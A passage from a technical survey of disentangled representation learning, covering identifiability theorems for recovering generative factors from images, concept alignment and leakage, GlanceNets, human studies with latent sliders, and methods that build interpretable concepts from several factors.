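Their method needs no neural network. It finds the nearest neighbours of each image, applies PCA within each neighbourhood, and joins the local coordinates into one map of the data set. Linear ICA then rotates the map. For 3,000 images of a white square on a black background, the map contained a linear mixture of the square's two position coordinates, and ICA separated them.

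Horan and colleagues also used an image generator to make eight sets of realistic pictures, each with two known factors. For cats that varied in pose and fur colour, the factors recovered by their method had an MCC of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. Over all eight sets, the standard autoencoders did no better than plain PCA. But the test suited the method, because the "true" factors were directions that PCA had found inside the image generator, and the researchers varied them independently and uniformly.

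Local isometry is plausible for the position of a shape but not for all of dSprites. A large heart has a longer outline than a small one, so moving it by one pixel changes more of the image. The effect of position therefore depends on size, and rescaling each factor separately can't remove this dependence.

### Recovery when effects are at right angles

A weaker assumption is that the columns are at right angles but can have any length. This is the condition that Gresele and colleagues proposed under the name independent mechanism analysis. To measure violations of it, they use the average of

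ln ‖c₁‖ + … + ln ‖c_d‖ − ln |det J|,

which compares the product of the column lengths with the volume that the columns span. It is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. In the example with factors a and b, it is 0 for the correct code and ln(5/3), or about 0.51, for the rotated one. A VAE's noise penalises the same product of lengths, although nobody designed it to. As *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) points out, the measure doesn't react when somebody reorders the factors or transforms each one separately, so it penalises only genuine mixing.

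The formula applies when there are as many observed variables as factors. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, extend the approach to images, which have many more pixels than factors, and show that it still avoids several of the known false solutions. This does not rule out other false solutions.

Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, prove a full identifiability result for conformal maps, whose Jacobian columns all have the same length at any one point, though that length may vary between points. Three or more independent factors can then be recovered up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale, if at most one is Gaussian and the densities aren't pathological. The same holds for two factors if each has a bounded range and a density that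 neither vanishes nor grows without limit within it. If each factor may first be stretched in its own way, the factors can be recovered up to such stretching.

For orthogonal columns in general, Buchholz and colleagues could prove only local identifiability. Roughly, this means that gradual changes can't turn the true solution into a false one, but a false solution may still exist further away. They also proved that functions restricted only to preserve volume aren't identifiable even locally.

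### Recovery from clusters or jumps in the data

Another approach restricts the geometry less and the distribution of the factors more. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) assumes that the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians, so their values form overlapping clusters. It also assumes that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning it is made of linear pieces with shifts. All networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative inputs with zero, have this form. The paper proves that both the latent space and the decoder are identifiable without class labels or any other auxiliary variable.

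However, these two assumptions cannot separate individual factors. An invertible linear map turns a mixture of Gaussians into another mixture of Gaussians, and a decoder that first undoes the map is still piecewise affine. The latent variables are therefore identifiable at best up to an affine transformation (a linear map and a shift), which allows the code (h + v, h − v). Separating them requires a further assumption, for example that the variables are independent within each cluster and that their variances change by different ratios from one cluster to another. The clusters could then serve the same purpose as the loud and quiet stretches of a recording, even though nobody has labelled them.

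The guarantee also depends on an exact match. A curved decoder like the one in Theorem 1's rival is not piecewise affine, but a network with enough pieces can approximate it as closely as we like. With a limited number of images, the curved decoder and its approximation might be hard to tell apart.

*On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) assumes only that the mapping is smooth and invertible, and allows the factors to be dependent. It relies on sudden jumps in how often factor values occur. For example, objects above a certain size might suddenly be much rarer, wherever they are in the frame. A smooth, invertible mapping can bend this boundary but can't remove it. These weak assumptions guarantee recovery of only quantised factors, so a method could tell small objects from large ones but could not measure size within either group.

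### Orthogonality without independence

Simon and colleagues aim to prove identifiability for orthogonal columns in general, even when the factors depend on one another. Their definition of a factor has two parts. At every point, the effects of different factors must be at right angles:

(∂f/∂zᵢ)ᵀ(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j.

The other part restricts how these directions turn from one point to another. Take two permitted decoders for the same images, and let R(u) be the orthogonal matrix that relates their column directions at the code u. The condition is

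∂ᵢᵏR(u) = 0 for all i and all k ≥ 1 ⇒ ∂^αR(u) = 0 for all |α| ≥ 1.

In words, if every derivative of R with respect to a single latent variable is zero at some point, then every mixed derivative must be zero there too. With two latent variables, this forbids a rotation by the angle u₁u₂. Starting from (0, 0), changing u₁ or u₂ alone leaves the angle at zero, but changing both rotates the directions. Simon and colleagues argue that such a rotation would be an effect of the two factors together and not of either one alone, which contradicts the idea of separate factors.

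The decoder must also be invertible and analytic (so smooth that its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere), and it must remain well behaved as factors approach their extremes. Simon and colleagues then prove identifiability, up to order and a separate transformation of each factor, in two cases:

- The factors are independent, and at most one is Gaussian.
- The factors may be dependent, but each has a bounded range and every combination of values can occur.

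Altitude and temperature could satisfy the conditions of the dependent case. They are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is possible. If a data set contains no such rooms, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

For dependent factors, the proof starts by rescaling each factor so that all possible combinations fill a cube. The function that translates one valid code into another maps the cube onto itself, with faces going to faces and edges to edges. A move within a face keeps its image on the corresponding face, which fixes one column of R there. Along an edge, enough faces meet to fix all of R, which can then only reorder the axes or flip their signs. R is therefore constant along every edge that meets at a corner. The condition on joint changes extends this constancy to all directions at the corner, and analyticity extends it to the whole cube.

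Without the condition on joint changes, the argument would not extend beyond the edges. This condition compares two decoders, so it determines which rival decoders are allowed. It is therefore a substantial assumption, and it is harder to interpret than the requirement of right angles.

### A ball in Cartesian or polar coordinates

Simon and colleagues illustrate the dependent case with the position of a ball on a field. One code uses Cartesian coordinates (x, y), and another uses the distance r and angle θ from a fixed point. When r changes, the ball moves in the direction (cos θ, sin θ). When θ changes, it moves in the direction (−r sin θ, r cos θ). These are at right angles, since

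−r cos θ sin θ + r sin θ cos θ = 0.

Both codes therefore meet the orthogonality condition, although each coordinate of one depends on both coordinates of the other.

If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, its Cartesian coordinates x and y are independent but its polar coordinates r and θ are not, so a preference for independent factors favours x and y. Even if x and y are dependent, Simon and colleagues prefer them because every combination of x and y can occur. A rectangular field rules out some combinations of r and θ, since the largest distances are possible only towards a corner.

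The preference depends on the shape of the field. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, every distance can occur with every angle, but many combinations of x and y fall outside the field, so the same theorem would select the polar code. The "true" factors therefore depend on where people played, even if the ball and the camera were identical in both cases.

### Tests of the orthogonality result

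Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The factors were independent in half of the experiments and dependent in the other half. For half of the models, they added the measure from Gresele and colleagues as a penalty for columns that weren't orthogonal. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. The table gives average scores for six independent factors, with two VAEs for comparison.

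| Model | MCC | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Flow without penalty | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Flow with orthogonality penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Results for dependent factors were similar. This is good evidence that orthogonality can identify factors in practice when the data satisfy the assumptions, as these data did by construction. Under the usual settings, the dependent factors also came from a mixture that was at least one quarter uniform, so even the least likely combinations weren't extremely rare.

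In practice, training did not always recover the factors, despite the theorem. Some models folded the space of factors onto itself and still fitted the data well, and recovery was worse with nine factors. Simon and colleagues reduced the problem with an extra penalty that keeps codes inside the expected region, but this requires some knowledge of the region. They didn't try the orthogonality penalty on images, because it needs the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for data that large.

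### Factors that affect different pixels

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also define factors by their effects rather than their distribution. A factor can be a whole object described by several variables. Under the strictest version of their definition, each pixel depends on at most one factor. For example, images might show a heart and a square that never touch. If a learned code consists of two blocks that affect separate pixels, one block must describe the heart and the other the square, provided that neither object splits into smaller parts that also affect separate pixels.

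The theorem identifies the blocks only up to their order and any invertible transformation within each, so the heart's size and position can remain mixed. The strict version would not help separate the factors of dSprites, because size, position and orientation all change the pixels along the same outline.

Shadows, reflections and overlapping objects also violate it, so Matthes and colleagues offer weaker versions:

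- Two factors may affect some of the same pixels if neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's. This allows partial overlap, but fails if an object is visible only as a reflection.
- The true division into factors must give the Jacobian with the fewest non-zero entries. For factors described by a single variable, this holds if each shares less than half of its pixels with the others.
- The image must be a sum of separate pictures, one for each factor. This generally excludes shadows and objects that partly hide others.

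Some of these versions need further technical conditions, but none requires the factors to be independent. The condition on non-zero entries is intractable to optimise directly, so Matthes and colleagues trained autoencoders with a simpler penalty on pixels that respond to several blocks. This penalty worked for small overlaps in artificial data, but more runs ended in poor solutions as the overlap grew.

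They also note that orthogonality is weaker than it may seem, because without assumptions about the factors' distribution, even local isometry identifies the factors only up to an affine transformation. Simon and colleagues' result for dependent factors is consistent with this, since it requires that all combinations of factor values occur, which is itself an assumption about the distribution.

### Whether these results contradict Theorem 1

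The later proofs don't conflict with Theorem 1, although Simon and colleagues say that their findings challenge the impossibility claims about unsupervised disentanglement. Theorem 1 is about arbitrary generative models, and Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that methods with more assumptions could succeed. The later results restrict the images, the factors or both.

| Result | Assumption about the images | Assumption about the factors | Recovered up to |
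|---|---|---|---|
| Horan and colleagues | Local isometry, after rescaling and linear mixing | Independent, non-Gaussian | Order, separate transformations |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Conformal map | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Order, sign, shift, common scale |
| *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* | Piecewise affine decoder | Mixture of Gaussians | Affine transformation at best, unless more is assumed |
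| Simon and colleagues | Orthogonal columns, restricted joint changes | Independent with at most one Gaussian, or bounded with all combinations possible | Order, separate transformations |
| Matthes and colleagues | Factors affect different pixels, or a weaker version | Able to vary freely | Order of blocks, any transformation within a block |

Such an assumption rules out the rival code in the worked rotation. With the heart at (0.5, 0.9), raising one of that code's coordinates moves the heart right and down, and raising the other moves it right and up. These directions are only about 47 degrees apart, so a method that requires right angles rejects the code.

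The images alone still don't justify this rejection, because the method would return horizontal and vertical position even if the rival coordinates had generated the images.

These results show that quite general assumptions can be enough. A program that averages the positions of white pixels finds the position of a heart because its author knew what to look for. The assumptions of local isometry and orthogonality aren't specific to hearts or positions, and can also apply to cats or faces.

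### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Some properties of a code can be measured without labels. Horan and colleagues calculate an isometry score by rescaling each coordinate of a code so that the distances between codes match the distances between nearby images as closely as possible, then correlating the two sets of distances. For the cats, their own code scored 0.68 and the entangled autoencoder's scored 0.12, so a user could have rejected the autoencoder's code. But a high score doesn't show that a code is disentangled, because rotation preserves distances. If (h, v) is locally isometric, the rotated code (h + v, h − v)/√2 also scores highly, even though it mixes h and v.

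The score also measures the learned code, not the unknown factors. Horan and colleagues cite a theorem that any smooth surface of data has an approximately isometric description, so finding one is no evidence that the true factors are isometric. Similarly, a researcher can check whether the columns of a trained decoder are orthogonal, but training may have made them so.

Simon and colleagues accept this and treat orthogonality as a definition of what counts as a factor, not as a property to verify in a data set. This is consistent, but if the process that made the data has factors whose effects aren't at right angles, the definition excludes them and the theorem doesn't cover their recovery.

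Whether two effects are at right angles also depends on the measuring instrument. Suppose two sources affect two microphones by (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Doubling the volume of the first microphone gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 4 − 1 = 3, so they are no longer at right angles. The sources have not changed, and the recordings contain the same information. Zietlow and colleagues exploited a similar weakness when they altered images, since small changes to the pixels were enough to make VAEs prefer other axes.

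Assumptions about the distribution of the factors are just as hard to confirm. For the 3-D printer whose motors each move the head diagonally, the two motor positions are a rotated and rescaled version of horizontal and vertical position. Isometry therefore can't distinguish the two pairs, so the choice between them depends on independence. If the head is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular print bed, horizontal and vertical position are independent, while the motor positions generally aren't. The method of Horan and colleagues would return horizontal and vertical position, with a good isometry score and independent components, even though the motors generated the photographs. Someone would have to run one motor and watch the head move to discover this.

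## Why a correctly recovered factor may mean nothing to a person

Suppose someone runs one motor of the printer, learns that the motor positions are the true factors, and trains a model that recovers both exactly. A technician who wants to know whether the print head is too far to the left still can't tell from either number alone, because a sideways move involves both motors. The model has found the true factors, so this isn't the failure that Theorem 1 describes. The technician thinks in terms of left and right, which neither factor represents, and more accurate recovery of the motor positions wouldn't change that.

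Whitney warned that disentanglement and interpretability may diverge in unfamiliar kinds of data, and gave two invented examples. In the first, every pixel in a set of videos changes hue from frame to frame, and the change is larger the more letters there are in the Arabic word for the object shown there. The most disentangled representation would match that rule exactly, but Whitney thought it would be harder to interpret than a table of English object names with a colour change beside each. The second example is more realistic. The best single variable for predicting stock prices might be a blend of public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the chance that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates. An analyst would find three separate variables easier to understand, even if the blend described the market better.

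*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* states that identifiability is not sufficient for interpretability. It distinguishes whether anyone can interpret a factor at all from whether the factor corresponds to a meaningful concept. Identifiability helps with the first, because a factor that differs between equally good models has no fixed meaning, but not with the second, because what counts as meaningful depends on the person and the context. Researchers therefore often add information from people, such as concept labels.

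### World factors, machine dimensions and human concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, built a formal framework around this distinction. It has three sets of variables:

- G, the generative factors that cause an observation;
- M, the dimensions that a machine computes from the observation;
- H, the concepts that a particular person uses to describe it, and to which that person attaches names.

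The machine and the person receive the same image, and neither has direct access to the true generative factors (G). Research on disentanglement compares the machine's learned factors (M) with G, but somebody who wants to read the code needs M to match human concepts (H).

Their main example is a ripe apple. Biological processes in the tree make the apple look ripe, but most people don't understand them. "Redness" is not one of those causes, yet nearly everyone can recognise and name it, because noticing it has long been useful. A model that recovered the biological processes would be correct about G but wouldn't help most shoppers. Colour blindness is another example. Two wavelengths of light may both help produce an image, but a colour-blind observer can't tell them apart, so a dimension that records the difference corresponds to nothing in that observer's H. Which concepts are meaningful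 also depends on expertise. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines an organ), which means nothing to many patients.

A model can recover correct factors that are not the ones a person wants. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) points out that a computer can store colour as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) or as hue, saturation and brightness (HSV). Making an orange with the RGB values (1, 0.5, 0) half as bright gives (0.5, 0.25, 0), which changes two of the RGB numbers but only one of the HSV numbers. Raising only the blue value of the original orange from 0 to 0.25 changes both hue and saturation. RGB suits an engineer who builds screens, while HSV suits someone who wants "the same orange, but darker". As the paper notes, an unsupervised model has no information about which one its user prefers.

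### Concept alignment as a naming game

Marconato and colleagues call the match between M and H alignment. "Concept alignment" is a clearer name, because the idea is unrelated to the alignment of an AI system's goals. They explain it with a game in which a person tries to name the machine's dimensions after human concepts. The person has a knob for each concept, such as size or shape, and a display of M. In the simplest version, the size knob changes only the size of the object in the image. The person turns it and watches the display. If one dimension responds in a way the person can follow, they name it "size".

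In symbols, a dimension Mⱼ is aligned with a concept Hᵢ if

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Hᵢ, Nⱼ),

where Nⱼ is independent noise, and two conditions hold:

- **One factor per dimension:** as long as Hᵢ stays fixed, Mⱼ doesn't change, whatever anyone does to the other factors.
- **A monotonic link:** as Hᵢ increases, the average of Mⱼ over the noise always increases or always decreases.

Several dimensions may encode the same concept. A code that stores a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit is still aligned, because both numbers depend on the same underlying factor.

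Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second makes alignment a stronger requirement than disentanglement, and the six sizes in dSprites illustrate why.

| True size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched scale | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| Scrambled scale | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Both scales depend on size alone, and the size can be worked out from either. If no other dimension carries information about size, both get a perfect mutual information gap for it. On the stretched scale, increasing the size always raises the number, so a person soon sees what it means. On the scrambled scale, the number rises and falls irregularly as size increases, and its rank correlation with size is −0.03. A person could memorise the codes for six sizes but not for a thousand, and could not guess the code for a size they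 hadn't seen.

A VAE's noise makes a scrambled scale less likely, because a slip from 1 to 2 in the scrambled code would turn the second-smallest size into the largest. Many identifiability theorems guarantee that each factor is recovered up to an invertible function, which must be monotonic if it is continuous and the factor can take every value in some interval. Under those assumptions, such a theorem also rules out a scrambled scale and guarantees both conditions, but only with respect to G. The larger risk for the person reading the code is that G and H differ.

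The monotonic condition also excludes some codes that people can learn to read. The cosine of an angle fails the condition because it rises for half a turn and falls for the other half, but sine and cosine together give a clear direction. Marconato and colleagues give a looser, block-wise definition for groups of dimensions like these.

Changing one factor can change another. Heating metal changes its colour, so anyone who knows this expects a dimension for colour to change when they raise the temperature. If it didn't, they would have reason to doubt the names they had given the dimensions.

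Naming the dimensions takes much less work when the code is aligned with the concepts. With ten yes-or-no concepts and an aligned code, changing each concept once is enough to find its dimension. If an arbitrary invertible function connects the concepts to the code, the person may have to check all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

Marconato and colleagues treat perfect alignment as neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for understanding. People can misread an explanation made of well-aligned concepts because they are tired or the explanation contains too many concepts. Perfect alignment isn't always needed either, since a program that explains why it judged an apple ripe needs a dimension that matches "red", but its handling of "blue" hardly matters.

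### Concept leakage

Even a dimension trained on human labels can predict its label accurately and still carry information about something else, which researchers call concept leakage. This can happen in a concept bottleneck model, where one part of the network learns to predict labelled concepts and a simple classifier bases its decision on those predictions alone.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with dSprites. A network learns to encode shape and size from labels for both and is then frozen. A second program receives only the resulting dimensions and has to decide whether the object is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. Shape and size don't indicate position, so the program should do no better than chance. If it does better, position has leaked into the dimensions for shape and size. An explanation could then give "size" as the reason for a decision that depended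 on the object's position.

They measure leakage as the difference in average log-likelihood between the best possible classifier that can use the dimensions and the best one that can't. They prove that aligned dimensions have zero leakage. But zero leakage in a test with one label doesn't imply that the dimensions contain no information about the unwanted factors, as they claim. Suppose that objects are spread evenly over the frame and that the difference between horizontal and vertical position, h − v, has leaked into the code. By symmetry, knowing h − v doesn't help predict which of the two corners is nearer. The test would therefore find no leakage, although a different label based on position would reveal it.

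A year earlier, *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) had measured leakage and tried to prevent it. A GlanceNet is a VAE with two groups of latent variables. Labels tie the first group to interpretable factors, and only this group feeds the classifier. The second group helps reconstruct the image and need not be interpretable. A final step rejects an image as unlike the training data if the decoder reconstructs it badly or if its code lies far from the typical code of every class.

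Two tests measured leakage. In the first, the models learned the concepts "4" and "5" from handwritten images of only those two digits, and a classifier was then tested on sorting the other eight digits into odd and even. In the second, the models learned shape, size and rotation from dSprites images in which the object was always near the centre, and the classifier was tested on a question about position in images where the object's position varied. The table gives leakage as twice the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50%, so 80% leakage means 90% accuracy.

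| Model | Handwritten digits | dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without the rejection step | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

The middle row shows that the rejection step made the difference. The complete GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test digits and gave a random answer for every image it rejected. The code still contained the information, but the model did not use it for those images. This is compatible with the later proof, because the proof requires alignment on the test images. If a network has only seen objects near the centre, its training has not taught it to keep its "size" dimension independent of position.

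GlanceNets did improve alignment on images like those in training. Marconato and colleagues compared them with concept bottleneck models on dSprites, MPI3D and photographs of celebrities, at five levels of labelling, and found better alignment in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Their score was a linear version of DCI, which detects scrambled scales but also gives lower scores to some curved monotonic ones. However, it compared the learned dimensions with the data sets' own factors. In 2022 the researchers assumed that people can interpret some of these factors, and used those in place of human concepts. By 2023 they listed this assumption among GlanceNets' main weaknesses, together with the number of labels required.

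### What happened when people used the sliders

Disentanglement scores don't involve people. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether the scores still predict how well people can use a representation. Each participant saw a starting image, a target image and one slider per dimension, and had to move the sliders until the first image matched the second. Ross and colleagues expected people to do this faster if they understood the sliders.

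They used two data sets with known factors. One was dSprites. The other, Sinelines, consists of curves that add a straight line to a wave:

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

The five factors are the slope and height of the line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave. For each data set, 15 people recruited online solved five puzzles with each of three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a model whose sliders were the true factors. The last column shows how difficult they rated the puzzles, from 1 to 7.

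| Data set | Model | DCI | MIG | Puzzles solved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

Within each data set, people solved more puzzles when the disentanglement scores were higher. This supports using the scores as a rough guide to readability, but they work less well as a precise one. Both VAEs had a DCI score of 0.40, but people found the dSprites VAE nearly as hard as the autoencoder, while they found the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the true factors.

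Comments from graduate students who thought aloud in a small pilot suggest why. The Sinelines VAE had one slider for slope and another for height, and mixed up only the properties of the wave. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders moved the object diagonally, much like code B. The student who used it found this confusing, although they had named all five true factors during the first puzzle.

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler test, in which people looked at still pictures and judged whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. People did little better than guessing on the true factors of rotation and phase, because an angle near zero looks almost the same as one near a full turn. On Sinelines, with one type of display, they answered correctly more often for the autoencoder's dimensions (81%) than for the true factors (65%). Ross and colleagues blame the test, since participants said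 they had matched pictures without trying to understand the dimensions. Still, the test shows that a true factor people can read easily with a slider can be hard to read from a row of pictures.

A further experiment used handwritten digits, which have no known factors, and 105 online participants, 15 for each model. Participants solved 38% of the puzzles with a five-dimensional autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 62% with a β-TCVAE and 73% with a β-TCVAE also trained on digit labels. With groups this small, only the difference between the autoencoder and the label-trained model is reasonably secure. That difference may be an underestimate, because Ross and colleagues excluded people who solved no puzzles, which removed the most participants from the hardest model's group. In a separate session with ten students, nine found the label-trained model the easiest to understand, largely because it let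 them choose the digit, a human concept that the labels had supplied.

The study can't settle whether disentanglement helps people understand unfamiliar data, because its true factors were ones people could already name, such as size, position and slope. No participant had to use a slider for a factor like Whitney's blend of market forces.

### The case for familiar images

We have good reason to expect true factors and human concepts to agree for pictures of ordinary objects. Whitney thought people are so good at working out what generates sights and sounds that their minds use highly disentangled representations of them. Higgins and colleagues found that β-VAE's axes often matched the ones people would choose, which is consistent with this.

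Zhu and colleagues accept that no model can determine whether its user wants RGB or HSV, but they think people can easily distinguish meaningful changes in an image from meaningless ones, and that the meaningful ones look simpler. To test this, they took a model of 3D Shapes with one dimension for wall colour and one for floor colour, and rotated the pair through a range of angles. They then added up how much the picture appeared to change along an axis, using distances computed by an image-recognition network. The total had local minima exactly where the axes coincided with pure wall colour and pure floor colour, whereas a test of independence would have given the same result at every angle.

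They used this measure to choose models without needing factor labels, and tested it on the 1,800 dSprites models from the 2019 study. Its rank correlation with DCI disentanglement was 0.44 over all the models, and rose to 0.72 when they excluded models with four or fewer active dimensions, which can look simple because they ignore some of the factors. That seems better than any label-free quantity in the original study, though the correlation with the BetaVAE score was only 0.45 even after the exclusion.

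The result probably depends on the kind of data. Networks that measure how different two pictures look are usually trained on photographs that people have labelled, so their measurements indirectly reflect some human judgement. Stock prices have no comparable measure, so an analyst would first have to decide what counts as a simple change.

### Whose concepts?

So far H has stood for one person's concepts, but concepts differ between people. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States about common animals or well-known politicians. Each person got one target word, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of alternatives, and chose which of each pair was more similar to the target, for example whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Every question came up twice.

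People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people drawn at random agreed only 50% of the time. The high repeat rate is evidence that people weren't guessing, which would also produce 50% agreement between people when there are two options. Marti and colleagues estimate from the patterns of answers that a common noun has at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. Participants were mostly unaware of this variation and overestimated how often others would agree with them.

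Some of the variation may come from how people understand "similar" rather than "finch". One person might compare animals by habitat and another by body shape, and Marti and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements depend on which features people compare. People also talk about finches without trouble, which supports Marconato and colleagues' view that approximate alignment is often enough. The differences matter more when a model learns from several annotators' pooled labels, because its "finch" may then match no single annotator's concept.

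People can define even size in several ways. One annotator might judge the size of a dSprites object by its width and another by its area. For hearts alone, both would rank the objects in the same order, so a single dimension could be aligned with either concept. Once squares and ellipses are included, a wider shape may have a smaller area than a narrower one. For the second annotator, "size" then depends on both the size setting and the shape.

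People also disagree about clear examples of a concept, not just borderline ones. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), 253 people adjusted cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, each changing one feature with a slider before passing the face on to the next person. Another 684 people then rated the emotions in 1,028 of the faces. They disagreed more about how well "happy" described the happy faces than about how well it described the ambiguous ones. For "sad", they disagreed only slightly less about the sad faces than about the ambiguous ones.

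The program that draws these faces has eight settings, including the shapes of the mouth, eyebrows and hair. A model that recovered all eight exactly would have no dimension for happiness, although the participants had no difficulty using the sliders to make a face happier.

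## How a concept that mixes several factors can be easy to read

A cartoon face looks happy because of several features, including its mouth and eyebrows, yet people recognise the expression immediately. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models*, argue that useful concepts often combine factors in this way. The factors behind a data set stay the same, but the concepts a person needs depend on the question they are asking. In complex data, single factors may also be poor cues even when a combination of them is easy to understand. Sinha and colleagues therefore build concepts out of factors instead of treating each factor as a concept.

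Their example comes from dSprites. One person wants to know whether an image shows a heart on the left, which depends on shape and horizontal position h. Another wants to know whether it shows a heart in the top half, which depends on shape and vertical position v.

| Shape | Position (h, v) | Heart on the left? | Heart in the top half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | (0.2, 0.8) | Yes | Yes |
| Heart | (0.7, 0.8) | No | Yes |
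| Heart | (0.7, 0.3) | No | No |
| Square | (0.2, 0.8) | No | No |

A code made of these two answers is entangled. Each answer depends on two factors, and replacing the heart in the first row with a square changes both answers. A sixth of all dSprites images show a heart in the left half, so the answer to the first question carries 0.65 bits of information. Knowing the shape provides 0.32 of these bits, and knowing the half provides 0.19. The remaining 0.14 bits require knowing both. Even so, "heart on the left" is easy to understand. The phrase names the shape and the position and makes clear how they combine, so a person can apply it to a new image.

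### From factors to concepts to an answer

The model has three stages. A VAE computes a list of dimensions z, which should match the factors. A matrix A then determines how much each concept draws on each factor:

cᵢ = hᵢ(Aᵢ ∘ z) + noise.

Here Aᵢ is the column of weights for concept i, the symbol ∘ means that each factor is multiplied by its own weight, and hᵢ is a function that the model learns for that concept. If a factor's weight is zero, it can't affect the concept. The last stage answers the question with a weighted sum of the concepts,

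y = σ(w₀ + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ),

where σ is again the logistic function.

Some questions require a curved hᵢ. One dSprites task is to find ellipses on the right. Suppose the code stores a square as 1, an ellipse as 2 and a heart as 3. In any weighted sum of shape and position, an ellipse scores halfway between a square and a heart in the same place. If the ellipse is above the threshold, at least one of the other two is too. A curved function avoids this because it can be highest at 2.

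Training lasts for 50 passes through the data. During the first 10, A and the final weights stay fixed so that the VAE can start separating the factors. All the parts then train together, and their training objectives conflict. When Sinha and colleagues gave more weight to answering the question correctly, accuracy rose but the model recovered the factors less well.

They measured recovery with the maximal information coefficient (MIC). It sorts the values of two variables into bins, divides their mutual information by the maximum those bins allow, and takes the highest result across different binnings. The highest possible score is 1.

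| Model | dSprites | 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE without labels | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Model with concepts | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| β-VAE with full supervision | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The model with concepts recovered the factors better than the unsupervised β-VAE, but it also trains on factor labels, so the improvement is not evidence that concepts help to find factors. Sinha and colleagues include the labels because factors are not identifiable without supervision. The supervised β-VAE is a fairer comparison, and it recovered the factors better than the model with concepts. Sinha and colleagues attribute this difference to the model having to learn concepts at the same time.

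To find which factors a concept used, they took the concept with the largest weight in the final sum and looked for its largest entries in A. For "heart on the left", these belonged to shape and horizontal position, the two relevant factors. The table shows the average share of relevant factors this procedure found for questions that depended on two or three factors.

| Constraint on A | dSprites, two | dSprites, three | 3D Shapes, two | 3D Shapes, three |
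|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 71% | 44% | 41% |
| Rescaling and clipping the entries | 80% | 75% | 56% | 51% |

On dSprites, a further penalty on the overall size of the matrix raised the shares to 93% and 88%. These percentages are rough because there were only nine dSprites questions, three of which involved three factors.

### Whether the concepts are readable

Sinha and colleagues created each question by choosing two or three factors at random and setting a condition on each. Their results therefore show how often the method recovers the parts of a rule defined in terms of factors. No people took part, so the results don't show whether the concepts are easy to understand.

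An example of this gap is the 3D Shapes question of whether the floor hue and the wall hue are both at or below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That range covers about half of the colour wheel and has no everyday name. A model that learned this concept perfectly would score as well in the evaluation as one that learned "heart on the left".

An earlier method from the same group does use human-labelled concepts. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *CoLiDR*, object to GlanceNets for matching each labelled concept with a single factor. In photographs of celebrities, "black hair" combines blackness with everything that makes up hair, and the same blackness may also contribute to a black beard. "Attractiveness" is subjective and depends on many factors. CoLiDR passes each dimension of a β-VAE through its own small network, then adds up the results with different weights for each concept. The sums are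 trained on the labels to match concepts such as "wavy hair".

Allowing mixtures made little difference to accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, CoLiDR reached 82.8% on the final task, the same as a concept bottleneck model, and a GlanceNet without its rejection step reached 81.4%. On photographs of animals, CoLiDR reached 52.1%, the concept bottleneck model 53.1% and the GlanceNet 51.7%. Errors in predicting the concepts were also similar, except on the animals, where the concept bottleneck model had the fewest. Sinha and colleagues used only objective labels, so these tests did not include "attractiveness".

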